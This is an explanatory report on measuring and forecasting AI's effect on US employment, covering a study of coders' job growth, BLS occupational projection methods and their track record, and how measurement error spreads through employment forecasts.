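Suppose 40% of coders work in software services, where other employment grew by 5%, and 60% work in banks, where it grew by 1%. Expected growth is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 2.6%. If the number of coders grew by only 1%, the 1.6-point shortfall is specific to coders.

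Crane and Soto combined any industry with fewer than ten respondents in a month with others in its broad sector. After ChatGPT's release, coders' employment growth relative to expectation was 3.2 percentage points a year lower than before. The difference was 3.7 points without this step and 3.1 points when the minimum was raised to 50 respondents. The same calculation over the whole period found no significant change among the fifth of workers least exposed to AI.

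The definition of a coder matters more, as the table shows.

| Who counts as a coder | Change in yearly growth relative to expectation (points) |
|---|---|
| Main definition | −3.2 |
| Main definition without software developers | −4.2 |
| Group about 25% smaller | −2.8 |
| Group about 25% larger | −1.9 (not significant) |
| Group about half the size | −1.2 (weakly significant) |
| Group about twice the size | −1.8 (weakly significant) |

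The fall is larger when developers are excluded, which suggests that they have fared better than other coders. The estimated decline would therefore probably have been steeper for programmers alone and milder for developers alone. All six estimates are negative, which is stronger evidence that there was a slowdown than that its size was 3%.

Crane and Soto then turned to employers' data, using the occupation survey to find industries in which more than 10% of staff are coders and the payroll survey to track total employment in them. Employment grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year from then until October 2022, and has since fallen by 1% a year. That left employment about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it, so the decline looks like the end of a hiring boom. Advertisements for software developers on Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, then stayed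 mostly flat. Coders' average pay showed no break in trend in 2022.

Coders therefore seem to have had two problems. Their industries stopped growing, for reasons that may have little to do with AI, and employers within those industries shifted away from coders. It is hard to tell when that shift began. The gap between actual and expected employment did not clearly widen until mid-2024, but a formal test put one of the breaks in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto think this earlier break reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

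Three percentage points a year over three years comes to about 500,000 coder jobs. Crane and Soto do not say that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy. Many people who would have been coders found other work, and some may now write code with AI under another job title, such as manager.

TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, argues instead from the history of software that higher productivity has made software cheaper and better, and that demand has grown enough to employ more developers. The two views are compatible, because the number of coders has kept growing, but more slowly than before. However, TPRI's argument shows a weakness in the calculation of expected growth. If AI makes software cheaper and software companies hire more sales staff as a result, expected growth rises and the shortfall of coders looks bigger.

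Crane and Soto found the same pattern in historical data on bank tellers. Teller employment has been roughly flat since about 1980, but banking grew so much that the method shows a large loss of tellers relative to their industry. Cash machines contributed to both results by doing tellers' work and making branches cheaper to open.

### The Federal Reserve's review

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve Board published a broader staff review by Carollo and colleagues, based mostly on analysis completed in June. They concluded that AI's effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". They saw some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but little in the economy as a whole, and they expect most of the change to come later.

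The coder study fits this summary, since a loss of 500,000 coder jobs would be about 0.3% of American employment even if nobody had found other work. But the review doesn't independently confirm the study, because Leland Crane co-wrote both.

### When agreement is confirmation

Several sources that agree are more convincing than one only if their errors have different causes. The table shows the standard error of an average of several equally noisy sources as a fraction of a single source's standard error, both when the errors are independent and when half of each source's error variance comes from a shared flaw.

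| Number of sources | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 87% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |

With a shared flaw of this size, no number of sources could bring the error below 71%.

Private datasets share some flaws. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of an American Economic Association session, notes that they over-represent larger and more digitised employers. If junior jobs were shrinking at those firms and growing at small ones, payroll records, job advertisements and online profiles would all wrongly suggest a national decline. Studies of single companies may instead understate job losses. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their data, a dozen such studies could all find that AI eliminates few jobs.

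Studies that use the same exposure score can also agree because they put the same wrong occupations in the exposed group. Crane and Soto identified the most exposed fifth of workers using the scores by Eloundou and co-authors, and again using Anthropic's early data on the use of Claude. Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. The coder result is less vulnerable to this problem, since more than 98% of coders are in the top fifth on both measures.

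Two figures can also match by coincidence. Crane and Soto roughly estimated how many jobs would be lost if the relative decline among young workers in ADP's records were an absolute one. They got about 475,000, close to their own figure of 500,000. But the first figure covers people aged 22 to 25 in many occupations and the second covers coders of all ages, so neither can be used to check the other.

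The timing of the two studies' results is better evidence. Coders in the household survey fell clearly behind their industries in mid-2024, and the ADP researchers found that the decline of exposed young workers within firms became significant only in 2024. The two studies use different samples and make different comparisons, so a flaw in ADP's client list or in the household survey's occupation codes would not explain both results. The tax records that Tucker used cover nearly all employers and also show weaker hiring of young people in exposed industries. Together, the three sources make it unlikely that the slowdown is an artefact of one dataset, but they can't show that AI caused it.

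Linking private records to official ones would test for flaws in the private data more directly than comparing the two sources' results. Cajner and colleagues proposed matching some of ADP's records to BLS records on secure government computers. They could then compare ADP's clients with similar firms that use another payroll company, and see whether firms grow differently after joining ADP.

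## Forecasting AI's effect on employment

Students choosing a course and governments deciding which training to fund need estimates of how many clerks or programmers there will be in ten years, even though economists don't yet agree on what AI has already done. In the United States, the usual source is BLS, which publishes projections for about 800 occupations every year. Banks, consultancies and AI companies publish their own forecasts, which are often more dramatic. All of these forecasts start from the same imperfect data about the present.

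### The official projection, step by step

*Employment Projections*, a chapter of the BLS handbook of methods, describes six steps, the first five of which project employment by industry. BLS first projects the labour force from population projections and past trends in the share of people who work or look for work. It then uses a model of the whole economy to project GDP, assuming full employment in the final year. Next, it splits GDP into the products that people and firms will buy, calculates how much each industry must produce, and estimates how many workers each industry will need. The estimate of workers relies on past relationships between an industry's employment, output, wages and prices, plus a time trend that represents technology.

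The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations:

jobs in an occupation in 2035 = sum over industries of (industry's jobs in 2035 × the occupation's share of those jobs in 2035)

Most of the starting shares come from the occupation survey, which pools three years of answers. BLS economists raise or lower a share if they find evidence of a lasting change. The cause may be a change in what customers want, contracting out, higher productivity, or tasks moving to another occupation or a machine.

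Customer service representatives, for example, held 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, according to BLS's *Customer Service Representatives*. About 15% were in retail and 7% in professional, scientific and technical services. In its latest *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS projects that retail jobs will fall by 0.2% by 2035 and that jobs in professional services will grow by 8.6%. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical 10% cut in the representatives' share of each industry's jobs.

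| Industry | Representatives, 2025 | 2035, share unchanged | 2035, share cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 400,000 | 399,000 | 359,000 |
| Professional services | 187,000 | 203,000 | 182,000 |

With unchanged shares, the two industries together would need about 15,000 more representatives. With the cut, they would need 45,000 fewer.

Using its adjustments for every industry, BLS projects 2,524,100 representatives in 2035, a fall of 5%. If the occupation had kept its share of all American jobs, it would have grown by 3.5%, to about 2,759,000. The difference of about 235,000 jobs is not an estimate of AI's effect, because BLS attributes the falling demand to self-service systems and mobile apps as well as to more advanced automation.

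These 235,000 jobs don't disappear from the projection. The occupations' shares of an industry's jobs must add up to 100%, so if BLS cuts clerks from 10% to 8% of an industry with a million jobs, other occupations gain 20,000 jobs between them unless BLS also lowers the industry's total. Projected total employment depends mainly on the size of the labour force, and the method assumes full employment, so it can't project mass unemployment caused by AI. BLS's projection that the economy will add 5.9 million jobs by 2035 is therefore not evidence that AI will leave total employment unharmed.

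### Technology at its usual pace

BLS also assumes that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace, though it accepts that AI might speed them up. If productivity then rose equally in every industry, output would be higher but projected employment would be the same. Unequal gains would move jobs between industries, but BLS has no data to estimate them. BLS warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

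The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts its projections for individual occupations only on convincing evidence. BLS (2025) gives two earlier examples. In the early 2000s, BLS could see that digital cameras were replacing film, so it projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. Their employment fell by two-thirds, nearly three times as much as projected. In the 2010s, BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because it judged their effects too uncertain. It was right to wait, as the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

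BLS staff used AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, according to its *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. For the 2025–35 edition, they considered language models, image and video generators, and AI agents. Most of the resulting changes were in computing, the arts and media, business and office work, and law, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

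These judgements can reverse quickly. In its 2023–33 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected jobs for database administrators to grow by 8.2%, faster than average, because companies adopting AI would need better databases. In the next edition, it lowered the occupation's projected share of employment because automation and other roles were taking over its tasks.

The table gives some results for 2025–35, taken from the BLS release and from TechInformed.

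| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | −34% |
| Telephone operators | −28% |
| Data entry keyers | −26% |
| Customer service representatives | −5% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Web developers | +4% |
| Data scientists | +35% |

BLS expects employment of customer service representatives to fall and employment of web developers to grow, although both are in the highest official category of AI exposure. Also, not all of the steepest declines are due to AI. BLS attributes the fall in telephone operators to automated phone systems.

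BLS's job projections for office work changed very little over a year of rapid progress in AI. It now expects office and administrative occupations to lose 752,100 jobs over ten years, compared with 761,900 in the previous edition. However, it cut projected growth in computer and mathematical occupations from 10.1% to 7.3%.

The employment figure a projection starts from can change more between editions than the projection itself. In its previous edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of customer service representatives to fall from 2,814,000 in 2024 to 2,660,300 in 2034. The new edition starts from 2,666,000 in 2025, so almost all of the expected ten-year decline happened in the first year. The Bureau now projects a further 5% fall from there.

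The occupation survey shows a similar drop of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported. But in a plain average of the survey's six rounds, a 4.8% fall would mean that the two newest rounds were about 14% below the two they replaced, which came from three years earlier. The 4.8% is therefore better read as an average yearly fall over three years than as the fall in the latest year.

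Employers could cut 130,000 customer service representative jobs a year without dismissing anyone. BLS expects 289,500 openings a year in the occupation, all to replace people who leave it. It also expects the occupation to lose 14,000 jobs a year, which implies about 304,000 leavers. If employers left 43% of those leavers' posts unfilled, they would cut 130,000 jobs a year.

### How accurate the projections have been

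BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that the agency's 2014–24 projections had correctly predicted growth or decline 86% of the time. But total employment grew by 12.9% in that decade, about twice the 6.5% BLS had projected, and 18 of the 22 major occupational groups grew. A forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time.

BLS also compared its projections with the simple assumption that every occupation would keep its share of total employment. The projections were closer for 475 of 820 detailed occupations, and their total error in employment shares was 7% smaller. The share of office and administrative jobs changed by 2.07 percentage points, and BLS's projection was off by 1.44 points. Presumably it expected a fall of about 0.6 points, less than a third of the actual fall. As with the photographic workers, BLS seems to have foreseen the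 decline but underestimated its size.

Maxim Massenkoff tested the official forecasts in a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* In the later Anthropic study, he and McCrory summarised its finding that the forecasts got the direction right but added little to extending past trends in a straight line. An episode of The Indicator from Planet Money (2026) was more positive. According to its summary, BLS gets the direction right nearly 70% of the time and improves measurably on past trends. Occupations in the top third of projected growth grew by an average of 57% over two decades, against 12% for the bottom third. The two assessments are compatible, since a measurable improvement can still be small.

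A large improvement would be surprising because BLS itself relies heavily on past trends. Its analysts can add the most when a new technology breaks a trend, but they are deliberately cautious in those cases. The Cleveland Fed (2026) notes that the BLS projections are not designed to predict the sudden emergence of a technology.

BLS's projections of employment growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, who developed the exposure measure at Anthropic, took this as some validation of it. But the projections and the measure are not fully independent, because BLS used scores by Eloundou and co-authors to decide which occupations to examine, and Anthropic's measure also builds on those scores.

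### The jobs that were supposed to move abroad

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were at high risk of moving abroad. He scored occupations from 0 to 100, based on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether doing it remotely would lower its quality. Data entry scored high and cleaning scored low.

Twelve years later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's offshorability scores with job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of the 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable had grown and 11 had shrunk. The 26 occupations together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, while those in his next category had gained more than 1.5 million.

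Blinder had been right that people could do these jobs at a distance. The share of people working from home rose most in the occupations he had scored highest. Firms had mostly let their American staff work remotely instead of hiring abroad. (Ozimek was chief economist of Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, which had an interest in that conclusion.)

An AI exposure score has the same weakness when used as a forecast. Still, Ozimek's comparison doesn't rule out job losses from offshoring, because the occupations Blinder scored highly might have grown faster without it.

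### Other ways to forecast

The quickest alternative is to multiply:

jobs lost = exposed jobs × share of them at employers that adopt AI × share of those jobs that AI removes

Economists at Goldman Sachs, who have long based their estimates on which tasks AI could automate, reported in 2026 that AI could displace one in 11 workers. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* describes a narrower forecast based on O\*NET and BLS data. Forrester expects customer service job postings, already in decline, to fall further. A forecast made by multiplying its inputs is transparent, because anyone can change an input, but it leaves out jobs that AI creates unless the forecaster subtracts them from the jobs lost.

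Task-based economic models try to include some of the employment gains from AI. In the simplest version, AI raises output per worker by g, prices fall in proportion, and customers respond according to the elasticity of demand, ε (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%). Employment is then multiplied by (1 + g)^(ε − 1). If each clerk handles 25% more claims, employment falls by 11% when ε is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1 and rises by 12% when it is 1.5. Whether the forecast is a loss or a gain therefore depends on ε, which economists can only guess for services that AI has not yet made cheaper.

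A fuller model also has to account for where displaced workers go. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) used a network of past moves between occupations to estimate the unemployment that an assumed automation shock would cause in each occupation. Unemployment depended heavily on where workers started, because some occupations offered very few others to move to. If coding errors have added moves that never happened to such a network, the model will overstate workers' options and probably understate unemployment.

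Some forecasts rely on surveys of what people expect. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, American executives expected a 1.2% cut in jobs over three years, which would be about 2 million jobs if it applied to the whole economy. But their answers leave out jobs at companies that don't yet exist. Asking economists instead does not help much. Graetz, in *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future*, describes strong disagreement among them about future demand for labour, and a poor record of predicting technological breakthroughs.

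Forecasters can also extend a recent trend without identifying its causes. If the number of customer service representatives kept falling by 4.8% a year from its 2025 level, there would be about 1.63 million in 2035, nearly 900,000 fewer than BLS projects. This calculation assumes that whatever drove the fall, AI or not, will continue for ten years.

Researchers have also used language models to forecast job postings. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, gave three models Indeed's postings for 55 sectors up to 2023 and asked them to predict postings for 2024 and 2025. They asked for the numbers directly in some prompts, asked for growth multipliers in others, and told the model to list relevant events first in others. They compared the results with a moving average, which uses the mean of the last three values as the forecast for the next.

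For quarterly forecasts, the moving average had a typical error of about 23 points (average squared error 526) on an index that stood at 100 in February 2020, against about 35 points (1,206) for the best model, GPT-4o-mini. For yearly forecasts, GPT-4o-mini did better, with a typical error of about 26 points against 39 for the moving average. Asking for quarterly multipliers produced much larger errors, because they compounded from one quarter to the next, and one model's squared error exceeded 10^29.

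All three models date from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The models did unusually well on a different set of forecasts, for 2020 to 2024, which overlapped with their training data, and Osborn and colleagues attribute this to leakage. A fair test therefore needs figures published after a model's training ended, and few of these exist for a recent model.

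### How measurement error enters a forecast

The multiplication above needs a figure for adoption and one for job loss, and measurements of both vary widely. In late 2025, the Census Bureau's survey implied that 32% of workers were at firms that used AI, while a survey of executives implied 78%. For job loss, the low value is 1.5%, equivalent to a 19% cut confined to people aged 22 to 25. The high value is 9%, equal to three years of the shortfall that Crane and Soto found among coders. Neither is a measured effect of adoption, but both are within the range that researchers discuss. The table applies these figures to the 43 million people in the most exposed quarter of the labour force.

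| Share at firms that use AI | 1.5% of their jobs lost | 9% of their jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 206,000 | 1,238,000 |
| 78% | 503,000 | 3,019,000 |

The largest total is almost 15 times the smallest, even though the number of exposed workers is the same throughout. That number is uncertain too, because which workers count as exposed depends on the exposure score used.

If the errors in the three inputs are independent, their relative sizes combine roughly like this:

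(relative error of the total)² ≈ sum of (relative error of each input)²

Multiplying three inputs that are each uncertain by 30% gives a result that is uncertain by about 52% if their errors are independent. The uncertainty can be larger if the errors share a source, such as a flawed exposure score that affects both the number of exposed jobs and the estimated loss.

An error in the current adoption rate distorts forecasts of job losses even if economists know the current loss exactly. Suppose AI has removed 1% of the 43 million jobs, or 430,000, and a forecaster expects adoption to reach 90%, with losses growing in proportion. The total will reach 1.2 million if current adoption is 32%, but about 500,000 if it is already 78%. The higher adoption rate gives a smaller forecast because it implies that most of the effect has already happened.

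BLS publishes its projections to the nearest hundred jobs, without ranges. It advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes instead of the exact values.

### Why forecasters need official figures they can check

A forecast that AI will displace one in 11 workers can't be checked against any published series, because displacement is measured relative to what employment would have been without AI. Published data can be used to check a forecast that there will be 2,524,100 customer service representatives in 2035, or Dario Amodei's prediction about the unemployment rate, which BLS publishes every month.

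Checking a forecast for one occupation is much slower. A month's sample in the household survey would include only about 760 customer service representatives. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, employment in the occupation would have to change by about 14% between two separate months before a researcher could expect to detect the change. That is nearly three times the decline that BLS projects over ten years.

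The occupation survey is more precise, but its May 2035 estimate will include answers from as early as November 2032, and BLS will probably publish it in spring 2036. By then the 2028 occupation codes will have replaced the ones in the projection, and BLS already says such changes make detailed forecasts harder to judge. Private counts don't avoid the delay. Lightcast builds its job counts by applying staffing patterns from the occupation survey to QCEW's industry totals, according to its *Occupation Employment Process*.

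Forecasters could make shorter-term predictions, which official data can test sooner. BLS doesn't project the years before 2035, but a straight line to its 2035 figure gives about 2.61 million customer service representatives in 2029. Extending the recent 4.8% yearly fall gives 2.19 million. The occupation survey's May 2029 estimates, due in spring 2030, should be precise enough to distinguish the two, although pooling data across years will hide part of any sudden fall.

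### What the forecasters assume

Forecasters can expect AI to have small effects on employment and still think it is capable. BLS accepts that AI can speed up much of the work of developers, lawyers and clerks. It assumes that employers will take years to reorganise around the technology, that people will still have to check the results and deal with customers, and that cheaper services will often bring in more business. Its main evidence is that displacement has usually taken longer than technologists expected, and that jobs in many affected occupations kept growing. *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, a presentation by the BLS economist Handel, treats extreme automation scenarios as the latest in a series of theories about what computers do to workers.

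Forecasts of large effects assume that this history is a poor guide. AI is improving quickly and applies to many occupations at once, so employers may also be automating neighbouring occupations when displaced clerks look for new work. Demand may not grow fast enough to make up for the work that AI takes over, and AI may also do some of the new tasks it creates. On this view, photographic workers are a better precedent than truck drivers, because most of their jobs disappeared within ten years once digital cameras were good enough. Joseph Briggs's finding about recessions suggests that the change could be abrupt if companies put off their cuts until the next downturn.

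Current employment figures can't settle whether AI's effect will stay small or grow quickly, because a small effect today is consistent with both. Suppose AI removes 0.25% of exposed jobs in the first year. If the yearly loss stays the same, the total after six years is 1.5%. If it doubles every year, the total is nearly 16%. After three years the totals would be 0.75% and 1.75%, a gap of one percentage point, which is about the smallest rise in unemployment that Massenkoff and McCrory could have detected.
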